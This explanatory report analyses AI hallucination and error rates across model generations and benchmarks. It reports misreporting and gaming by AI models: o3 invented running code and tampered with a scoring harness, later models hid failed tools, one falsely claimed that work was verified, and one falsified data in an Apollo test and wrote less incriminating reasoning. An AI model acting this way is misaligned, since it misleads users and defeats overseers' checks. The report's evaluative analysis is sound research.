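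In May the New York Times brought the subject to a much larger audience with an article that ran in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025). The article began with a support chatbot for the programming tool Cursor that had invented a company policy, then reported error rates of up to 79% in newer systems. The 79% figure came from o4-mini, a small model, on SimpleQA, a deliberately hard test. The article gave no accuracy figures, so readers didn't learn that o3 had answered more questions correctly than o1.

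Willison found the PersonQA rise interesting, but doubted that it merited dozens of headlines. He was right that the first headlines rested on one undisclosed test. According to his post, the card originally contained only the PersonQA results. OpenAI later added results from SimpleQA, a public test, and remarked that the effect "appears minor" there. The rise was 7 points on SimpleQA, compared with 17 on PersonQA.

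Sanders, interviewed for Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), objected to the Times article on other grounds, arguing that reasoning models hallucinate more because they "take more swings at the plate". The table supports this for o3 on PersonQA, where the extra attempts produced both more right answers and more wrong ones, though the wrong ones can still do harm.

### What OpenAI said about the cause

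OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less world knowledge. That explains its low accuracy, but a model with little knowledge can still abstain. The small model o1-mini answered only 20% of PersonQA's questions correctly in December, yet its error rate was slightly below GPT-4o's because it left about half the questions unanswered. o4-mini had more knowledge than o1-mini and answered far more often, so its error rate reflects its tendency to answer as well as its size.

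OpenAI wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more accurate claims and more hallucinated ones. This doesn't explain why o3 makes more claims. OpenAI added that more research was needed, and a spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told the Times that hallucinations are "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models".

OpenAI's earlier results support Raila's statement. The first reasoning models abstained more on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, and OpenAI suggested in *Introducing SimpleQA* that they might be using their reasoning to recognise when they didn't know an answer. In the December card, o1 had a lower error rate than GPT-4o on both tests. OpenAI trained o1, like o3, with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, so something more specific must have changed between the two models.

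In August 2025 OpenAI suggested one possible explanation. After testing its own models and Anthropic's without web access, it wrote that the models may be optimised on the assumption that they can browse, and that SimpleQA is almost trivial for current models when they can. This is plausible for o3, which OpenAI trained to use tools, including web search, while reasoning. A model that usually looks up facts may have had little practice at declining to answer when it can't. If so, the April figures overstate how often o3 misled people who used it with search. But OpenAI reported no experiment that tested this explanation.

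A month later, OpenAI published its general argument about rewards for guessing. The argument would fit o3, but OpenAI didn't connect it to any particular step in o3's training. OpenAI added a new section to its online copy of the system card in April 2026, but the card still contains the sentence about needing more research.

In the Times article, Laura Perez-Beltrachini of the University of Edinburgh suggested that models trained heavily on one kind of task start to forget others. But if o3 had forgotten many facts, its accuracy should have dropped, and it rose on both tests. The article also suggested that errors accumulate over a long chain of thought. In the experiments that varied how long a single model reasoned, more reasoning usually lowered error rates or left them about the same, so accumulated errors are at best a partial explanation.

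### Transluce and the invented actions

On the day of the release, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described a different kind of falsehood. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) reported that an early version of o3 often claimed to have taken actions it couldn't have taken. This version had no tool for running code, but it told users it had run some, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When a user asked for a random prime number, o3 claimed to have generated and checked one with a program. The number wasn't prime, and when the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying mistake.

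The researchers held some of these conversations themselves and used an AI system to hold many more. They found such inventions more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They then proposed several causes, which differ in whether a human judgement plays any part:

| Proposed cause | How it could lead to an invented action | Who does the judging |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination left over from pretraining | The model continues the text as a person who had run the code might | Nobody |
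| Reward hacking | Convincing answers score well when the judge can't check what the model did | Human raters, or a model that stands in for them |
| Agreement with the user | The user assumes that the model ran code, and the model goes along with it | Human raters, if they prefer agreeable answers |
| Rewards for correct final answers | Attempting an answer pays, and admitting that a task is impossible doesn't | Automatic grader |
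| Unfamiliar conditions | The model trained with tools and then had none | Nobody |
| Missing chain of thought | The model no longer has its earlier reasoning when a user asks how it got an answer, so it makes up an account | Nobody |

Of these possible explanations, only reward hacking and agreement with the user involve raters. All of them remain hypotheses because Transluce had no access to OpenAI's training, and several could be true at once.

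These inventions are closer to rater exploitation than a wrong date on PersonQA is. An answer key would expose the false prime, but not a false claim to have run a program if the final answer was right. A rater who sees only the text can't check that claim either, and might reward the answer because the claim makes it look more careful.

However, reasoning models did this more than GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. If preference training were the main cause, we would expect GPT-4o to do it at least as often. The difference suggests that the main cause is something OpenAI added for reasoning models, although o3's preference training may also have differed from GPT-4o's.

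Some of o3's false claims wouldn't please a rater. One user reported that o3 claimed to have needed a whole weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. Raters have no reason to prefer a model that takes longer. But a person given that job might truthfully say the same thing, so imitation of human writing explains the claim better than an attempt to win approval.

Complaints continued after the release. *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Peter Wildeford, a user who found o3 smarter than any other model but objected that it tried "to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts". Such reports show that the problem wasn't confined to the early version Transluce tested. They come from people who noticed the fabrication, so they can't show how often others missed it.

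The system card also contains a clear case of o3 exploiting an automated grader. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked the model to make a program run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timing functions so that the program appeared to finish almost at once. This is evidence that o3 could pursue a score instead of doing the task, but no human rater was involved.

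### Other developers' reasoning models

The Times article reported that independent tests showed hallucination rates rising in reasoning models from Google and DeepSeek as well. Its main evidence was a test by Vectara, a company that sells AI tools to businesses. Models summarise news articles, and Vectara counts the summaries that contain invented material. Rates for OpenAI's and Google's models had fallen to 1% or 2%, but o3 scored 6.8% and DeepSeek-R1 14.3%. eWeek's *AI’s Errors Are Increasing Despite Advances in Reasoning* adds rates of 8.7% to 16.5% for IBM's reasoning model Granite 3.2, depending on its size.

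In Vectara's test, the model is given the source text, so missing knowledge can't explain its errors, and refusing to guess at obscure facts wouldn't prevent them. The rise in errors on this test therefore needs a different explanation from the rise on PersonQA, although headlines called both hallucination. DeepSeek-R1 also didn't do worse on every test, since it was more accurate on SimpleQA than the model it was built from.

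In the August exercise, OpenAI asked o3 and two of Anthropic's 2025 reasoning models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for details about real people, using facts from Wikidata. OpenAI didn't say whether this test was related to PersonQA. A single wrong detail counted as a hallucination. The Claude models had very low error rates because they refused to answer so often, while o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses and many more wrong ones. When asked for a biography of the American sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, Opus 4 replied that it had no reliable information, and o3 wrote a correct one. But when a question mentioned unspecified "allegations" against the poet Asa Benveniste, o3 assumed they existed. Both Claude models declined to answer, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected the premise.

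On SimpleQA, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. The Claude models answered fewer questions, refusing as many as 70% across these evaluations. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because it knew its own models better and had designed the tests for those models. Even so, such a wide gap in error rates between two companies' reasoning models suggests that training a model to reason doesn't have to produce a high error rate.

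### Where raters could come into it

Compared with o1, o3 abstained less and made more errors. Raters who dislike "I don't know" could explain this, but so could an automatic grader that gives no credit for it. OpenAI hasn't published results from the stages of o3's training that could distinguish the two explanations.

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with RLHF but without the long chains of thought of a reasoning model. Its error rate on PersonQA was 19%, and it abstained on 3% of the questions. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered about 86% wrongly, compared with 80% for o3 and 30% for o1 in April. GPT-4.5 looked much better than o3 in the headlines because it knew more, but when it lacked an answer, it guessed at least as readily. A tendency to guess therefore evidently doesn't require a reasoning model's training. Raters may have encouraged it in GPT-4.5, or the model may have kept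 a pretrained model's habit of always producing some continuation.

In the o1 card, OpenAI wrote that deceptive behaviour could plausibly emerge during preference training (RLHF) if training for user satisfaction led to overly agreeable or inaccurate answers. It had GPT-4o read the chains of thought and final answers that o1-preview, an early version of o1, gave to about 100,000 synthetic prompts. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of the responses as deceptive. In 43 cases, or 0.04%, the chain of thought suggested that the model was aware of making something up, usually references that it couldn't look up. This method detects made-up content only if the chain of thought reveals it, so the true number may be higher. It also doesn't measure whether readers would have believed the references.

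People who used o3 without search probably came away with more false beliefs than users of o1, even if o3's errors were just as easy to spot. Suppose people recognised 53% of o1's wrong answers on PersonQA, the share Wen and colleagues measured for a different model before preference training. They would miss errors on about 7.5% of the questions. Because o3 answered 33% of the questions wrongly, they would have to recognise 77% of its wrong answers to miss no more than that. The April figures can't show whether o3's errors were harder to spot than o1's.

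## What developers' own tests have reported since

OpenAI's GPT-5 family, released in August 2025, included replacements for the models in the April dispute. According to OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking succeeded o3, gpt-5-thinking-mini succeeded o4-mini, and gpt-5-main, a faster model that doesn't reason at length, succeeded GPT-4o. OpenAI has kept publishing hallucination results since then, but it has changed the test several times, so the results don't form a single trend line.

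### An update that raised the error rate

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in mental distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives SimpleQA results from before and after the update. The last column again assumes that the remaining responses are abstentions.

| GPT-5 Instant | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
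| August version | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| October version | 44% | 52% | 4% |

The update achieved its aim. In difficult conversations that tested for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, the share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98%. But the new version gave about 130 more wrong answers on SimpleQA, which is more than chance would usually produce. With an error penalty of 1, its score would have dropped from about −3 to −8 per 100 questions. The rounded figures suggest that most of the extra errors replaced right answers, not abstentions, so the model seems to have lost some recall rather than started guessing more. OpenAI didn't comment on the change.

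GPT-5 Instant's rate of giving a wrong answer instead of abstaining was already 91% before the update, so it had little room to rise, and it was 93% afterwards. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the small reasoning model in the same family, the rate was 33%. The reasoning model therefore abstained far more readily than the fast one, the opposite of what headlines in spring 2025 would have led people to expect.

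### From an answer key to ordinary conversations

OpenAI used a different test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a grading model with web access looked for factual errors in replies to prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI measured the share of claims that contained an error and the share of responses that contained at least one major error.

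This is closer to what users experience than a list of obscure questions, but it has no answer key. The grading model has to judge which claims are false, and it can miss a false claim if the web doesn't have enough evidence to check it.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version, was on a par with its predecessors or slightly better. Aigazine, a news site, described the same results as a drop in hallucinations of roughly 30 to 40 percent and listed the rates:

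| | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 gave about a third fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5.1, but that is a difference of 3 percentage points, and its rate was only 1.5 points lower than GPT-5's. GPT-5.1 had been worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so part of GPT-5.2's improvement reversed an earlier rise in errors.

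The 0.8% and GPT-5 Instant's 52% come from tests that count different things, so they do not show that hallucination nearly disappeared within two months. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, and each response makes a single claim. A reply to an ordinary question may contain a dozen easy claims for each difficult one, which lowers the rate. Access to the web lowers it further. GPT-5.2 Thinking stayed below 1% in all five subject areas that OpenAI tested with browsing on, including tax, law and current news.

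### Harder prompts and moving baselines

OpenAI then tested models on prompts it expected them to fail. On high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance, GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model, produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. On conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. Claimer cautions that such results depend heavily on the prompts and evaluation method.

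The next models, the GPT-5.6 family, came in three sizes: Sol (the flagship), Terra, and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). OpenAI released them in July 2026 and put updated versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August versions, covers three sets of prompts: ordinary ChatGPT conversations that depended heavily on facts, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. Luna made more than 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% fewer on the other two sets.

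These improvements can be combined only if the prompts, the grader and GPT-5.5 Instant itself stayed the same across the tests, but OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both May and June. If they could be combined, a 52.5% drop in errors on high-stakes prompts from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, followed by a 60% drop from GPT-5.5 Instant to Sol, would mean that Sol made about 81% fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant.

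The size of Sol's reported improvement depends heavily on the comparison. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5. In August, the reported reduction was 60%, but OpenAI had changed the version of Sol, replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5 Instant as the baseline, and tested the models at their lowest reasoning settings, the ones most people use.

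Shorter answers may also have contributed. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, the August version of Sol wrote an average of 1,514 characters per answer, compared with 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant. If its other answers were shorter by the same proportion, each had about a fifth fewer claims. That could lower the share of responses with an error by at most a fifth, so length explains only a small part of a 60% drop. OpenAI corrects its health scores for length but does not describe doing so for its hallucination rates.

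A bigger problem is that the newer tests, unlike SimpleQA, don't count abstentions. A reply such as "I can't confirm that" contains no false claim, so the error rate falls whether a model learns a fact or learns to decline. Vaguer answers lower it too. The newer figures therefore can't show whether OpenAI's models know more or guess less.

### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI's most regular hallucination test now uses conversations in which a user of an earlier model flagged a factual error. OpenAI removes the personal details and has the new model answer. The any-error measure, which OpenAI calls the response-level hallucination rate, counts responses with any factual error. The repeat measure counts responses that reproduce the specific error the user flagged.

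Suppose an earlier model gave the wrong birth year for a novelist and a user flagged the error. If the new model gives the right year but credits her with someone else's book, it fails the any-error measure and passes the repeat measure.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI found that it repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. Sol probably replaced some of the old errors with new ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, with the largest gains at very low reasoning settings. In October, OpenAI used the test again for smaller models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum covers GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI advertises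 in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* as "a significant step up on factuality and coding".

| Model | Reported | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | October 2025 | SimpleQA | 52% wrong, up from 49% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | Prompts typical of ChatGPT use | 0.8% of claims wrong; major errors in 5.8% of responses |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 2026 | High-stakes prompts | 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant |
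| GPT-5.5 Instant | 2026 | Flagged conversations | 37.3% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July version | July 2026 | Flagged conversations | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | August 2026 | Fact-heavy, flagged and high-stakes prompts | About 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each set |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Flagged conversations | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |

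OpenAI warns that flagged conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the hallucination rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use. This matters little for comparing two models, but two other features of the test matter more.

A flagged conversation contains an error that somebody noticed. Rater exploitation would produce errors that people don't notice, so few of those would enter the test. In an invented example, a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 1,000 wrong. Of these errors, 600 are obvious and 400 are persuasive. Users report half of the obvious errors and 5% of the persuasive ones, so the flagged set contains 300 obvious errors and 20 persuasive ones. The next model repeats a third of the obvious errors and all of the persuasive ones, and it makes 300 new persuasive errors on questions that the old model got right.

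| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 600 | 200 |
| Persuasive errors | 400 | 700 |
| Errors that no user reports | 680 | 765 |
| Flagged errors repeated | 320 of 320 | 120 of 320 |

The new model has improved by more than 60% on the repeat measure, but the number of unreported errors has risen by an eighth. The 300 new errors don't affect the test result because the test includes no questions that the old model answered correctly.

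The test also favours successors. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and their errors are independent of each other. If the test consists of the first model's failures, the second model will get only 10% of them wrong, which looks like a 90% improvement even though the two models are equally accurate.

Real models tend to get the same questions wrong, which reduces the effect without removing it. If a tenth of the questions are hard, and each of two models gets 55% of those and 5% of the rest wrong, each is wrong on 10% of all questions. The second model would then be wrong on about a third of the questions the first got wrong, so it would still appear far better than the first even though their overall error rates are equal.

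Rerunning the old model on the same questions, as OpenAI appears to do for its comparisons, only partly removes the new model's advantage. The old model may now correctly answer a question it got wrong by chance, but it will get the question wrong every time if it has learned the fact wrongly. The new model's own wrongly learned facts mostly concern questions outside the test. The size of the advantage depends on which model made the flagged errors, and OpenAI attributes them only to its "prior models". If most came from models older than both of those it compares, the advantage largely cancels out.

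The July result for GPT-5.6 Sol fits this bias, because the model clearly improved only in repeating flagged errors less often, and that measure favours a different model most. Astra's improvement is harder to explain this way because it covered both measures, though the any-error measure also favours successors.

OpenAI could use its users' flags to roughly estimate how many errors escape notice. It could find errors in ordinary conversations with the method it used for GPT-5.2, check what share of them users had flagged, and compare that share across models. A falling share might suggest that errors were becoming harder to spot, but the share for any one model would mean little, because many users notice errors without reporting them.

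### Whether a model admits a failure

Some of OpenAI's tests come closer to rater exploitation because they check whether a model reveals a failure that the user can't see. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI asked questions about charts after removing the charts, gave the model a browsing tool that returned only errors, and set programming tasks that were impossible to complete. It also used a set of prompts like those that had led to deception in ChatGPT before, where deception means that a reply misrepresents the model's reasoning or its actions. Finally, it had a monitoring model read the chains of thought in a large sample of real traffic. OpenAI reported these rates of deception:

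| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like earlier cases of deception | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing chart, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient answer format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Browsing tool that returns errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible programming tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The overall rate fell sharply while results on two of the specific tests got much worse. OpenAI attributed part of the missing-chart result to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to say that the chart is missing. The formatting can account for the gap between 54.0% and 88.8%, but not for the rise from 34.1% to 54.0% where the format was lenient. OpenAI considered some of the programming result benign, because GPT-5.2 had tried to write a whole codebase from scratch when the task didn't match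 the codebase it had.

Answering a question about a missing chart with only a number would mislead anyone who thought the model had received the chart. But this doesn't show that raters taught GPT-5.2 to do it, because an automatic grader that accepts only an integer would also reward a guess.

The Astra card contains a simpler test of the same kind. OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, disables the search tool, and checks whether the final message mentions that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out about ten times as often as Astra. In a separate test of programming tasks, Sol made misleading statements, such as falsely reporting that it had completed or checked something, about four times as often as Astra. Transluce found the same kind of falsehood in o3.

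Readers can hardly tell an answer that doesn't mention a failed search from one based on a successful search, whichever model wrote it, so a lower rate of this failure should mean that fewer users are misled. That makes it more informative about hiding than an error rate on factual questions, where the detection rate could change from one model to the next. However, OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that it gives models in its own products to prevent such behaviour, and it chose the programming tasks because they were likely to provoke dishonesty. Also, a model that answers correctly from memory after a failed search misleads the user only about its source.

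OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the choice of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and reports that its training penalises cheating. It didn't test these changes separately. If the penalties were responsible, misreporting responds to reward, as guessing does, but it would still be unclear whether raters had encouraged the misreporting in earlier models.

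Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, tested Astra before its release on a simulated research task where the model could falsify data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. At one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra remarked in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

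### Concealed uncertainty in simulated conversations

Before releasing a model, OpenAI also tries to predict how it will behave in ordinary use. In what it calls a deployment simulation, it takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes the final reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then labels the replies for various kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI does the same with the previous model and compares the two.

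One of the labels is "concealed uncertainty". It probably covers much the same behaviour as a category OpenAI had listed for GPT-5.2, being more confident in the final answer than in the reasoning behind it. If raters prefer confident answers, preference training would probably reinforce this behaviour.

The simulation predicted that, in relative terms, GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent what work it had completed about 30% less often. The 10% figure is weak evidence. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it didn't correct for testing many categories at once. With 20 categories and no real changes, about two would appear significant. The simulated rates for GPT-5.5 also typically differed from those in its real traffic by a factor of 1.5. Comparing one simulation with another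 should cancel some of that error, but a 10% change is small compared with a factor of 1.5.

OpenAI also mentioned increases in some categories, which it did not consider particularly high-risk. Fabricated facts were apparently among them, since OpenAI explained that their overall rate was very low and that the model judging this category was less precise.

OpenAI found that Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 when doing programming work for OpenAI's staff, although the rate remained low. In one case, Sol changed a draft research paper to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false. A colleague reading the draft would have had no reason to doubt the claim, but when a person challenged it, Sol found that the program had been given the known answer.

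For Astra, OpenAI ran the simulation on 54,218 internal programming tasks. Minor misbehaviour, mostly overstated confidence or exaggerated success, appeared in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. Concealed uncertainty was among the categories that fell. The two reductions don't establish a trend, because the GPT-5.6 result came from public ChatGPT conversations and the Astra result from engineers' tasks.

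The labels also depend on what a model writes in its chain of thought, because the monitoring model looks there for doubt. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. A drop in flags for concealed doubts could therefore mean that a model conceals fewer doubts or that it writes fewer of them down. Sol had already shown a version of this problem in OpenAI's tests with unavailable tools. Its reasoning often treated the failure as temporary or planned to disclose it, and only the final reply presented unchecked work as finished. The broken-search test avoids this problem because it checks the final message.

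### Figures that changed after the launch

Outsiders have to take most of these results on trust. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, an article in Fortune, used archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra to follow the figures over a single day, 3 September, and into the next:

| Hallucination rate | Early copies | Copy from 5:20 p.m. | By the time of the article |
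|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |

The flagged-conversation test is the only hallucination test in the Astra card, so these rates probably come from it. Astra's rate was 66% below Sol's in the early copies and 79% below in the later one. Both rates fell by 2 to 3 points and then went back up, which suggests that the test or its settings changed, and not just Astra.

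OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, setup and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. A variation of a few points matters little for a score near 50%, but it is as large as a rate of 4.2%. The announcement also carried a disclaimer that the scores were the maximum at any level of reasoning, so the published rate may be the best of several.

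Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" of hallucination, not even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody can work out how much of a change is chance. With 500 items, a measured rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, and with 5,000 items about 0.6. They also pointed out that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions, which is better for its marketing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, a review of the July card, complained more broadly that OpenAI's cards leave out a lot that Anthropic's include.

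Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less surprised. He told Fortune that the version of the model, its computing budget and the grader's settings are often still changing in the last days before a launch. But he wanted companies to report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI does this in the Astra card's change log, where it notes that it corrected the model's health scores on 22 September because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. But Forlini had to reconstruct the changes to the hallucination rate in the announcement from the archived copies.

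## Independent benchmarks across model generations

Results from outside organisations are the best basis for comparing one generation of models with the next, because these organisations can give every company's models the same questions and the same grader, and they have no product launch to promote. But they also revise their tests, and each test counts errors differently.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

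Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed ambiguous ones. The team tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

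The models have no web search and must reply with only the answer. The instructions tell them to say so if they don't know or if they need more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A model that guesses therefore does so despite being told to abstain when it doesn't know.

A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The right answer on coal coke is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. Some replies counted as hallucinations are only incomplete. For example, under the grader's instructions, "1.5" is wrong if the correct software version is 1.5.0.

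Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and two other measures:

index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis calls the second one the hallucination rate. The index has an error penalty of 1 and runs from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this oddity and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. No model declined more than 58% of the questions.

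Any two of the three measures determine the third, so readers can calculate the share of all questions that a model got wrong for most of the models Artificial Analysis tests. Artificial Analysis seldom puts this figure in its headlines.

### Successive models from three developers

The figures below for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 come from the launch paper. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) covers GPT-5.5 and gives the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, whose index scores come from CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* covers Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A later copy of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, covers Claude Fable 5.1, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers Gemini 4 Carbon. Figures missing from the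 sources are calculated from the formulas, so some entries may be off by a point, and the last figure for Fable 5.1 by about four.

| | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (version 1.1 of the test) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
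| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |

Google's models changed the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about as often as Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. If the two models knew much the same facts, nearly all the additional questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro declined were ones it would have got wrong.

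The last column can wrongly suggest that a model has become much less honest, as Anthropic's figures show. The rate doubled from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.1, mainly because Fable 5.1 could answer most of the questions that Opus 4.7 had declined. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 21 more right answers and only 4 or 5 more wrong ones. Opus 4.7 would be preferable only if a wrong answer did roughly five times as much harm as a right answer did good.

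GPT-5.5 got 12 fewer questions per 100 wrong than GPT-5, but it also abstained less, and when it didn't answer correctly, it was more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain, compared with GPT-5. Artificial Analysis attributes the gain over GPT-5.4, the model in between, mostly to greater knowledge and only modestly to less guessing. GPT-5.5's index was 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's, which implies that GPT-5.4 was right on about half the questions and wrong on about 44%.

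OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, seems to have guessed less. It led the later copy of the leaderboard with an index of 44 but was not among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which was right on 65% of questions. Astra therefore can't have been right on much more than 65%, so it was wrong on at most about 21%. When it didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one instead of abstaining at most about 60% of the time. This is consistent with OpenAI's report that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor.

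### The argument over GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 drew the most criticism of any model on this test. In April 2026 it had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions the model failed to answer correctly, so it gave false answers to about 37% of all questions. Some readers took 86% to be the share of all answers that were false. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* makes the same mistake when it defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. Under that definition, Gemini 3 Pro's 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination rate would total more than 100%.

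Even 37% was poor compared with competing models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as accurate but was wrong on only 22%. GPT-5.5 gave about 11 more right answers per 100 questions than Opus 4.7, and 17 more wrong ones. The differences between o3 and o1 on PersonQA a year earlier were almost the same.

In an online discussion, a commenter writing as an OpenAI employee offered "a few biased defenses". The commenter said the test favours models that ask clarifying questions, runs without the web search that OpenAI trains its models to use, and records only whether a model attempted an answer, with no credit for hedges such as "I think it's X, but to be honest I'm not sure". The commenter added that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy and had improved on OpenAI's own test of conversations that had earlier led to hallucinations, but acknowledged that Anthropic had done better here and hoped OpenAI would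 catch up.

The point about search is true but weaker than it sounds. The instructions tell the model to say if it needs tools, and the grader counts such a reply as not attempted, without penalty. A model that normally looks things up could have replied that it needed tools on every question it was unsure of.

The complaint about hedging is partly right. The grader's instructions include an example of a reply graded as not attempted, which begins by admitting ignorance and then names two candidates. "I think it's X, but I'm not sure" doesn't clearly fit that example, so the grader would probably judge it on X. The demand for a bare answer also discourages hedging. But every model received the same instructions, and Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained far more often.

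The remark about clarifying questions also seems correct, since a reply asking for context counts as not attempted, though it is unknown how often models did this. The internal test's bias towards newer models makes the improvement hard to judge.

### A leaderboard that takes points away for guessing

The benchmark's second version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Version 1.1 also uses a different grading model from the one in the launch paper. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

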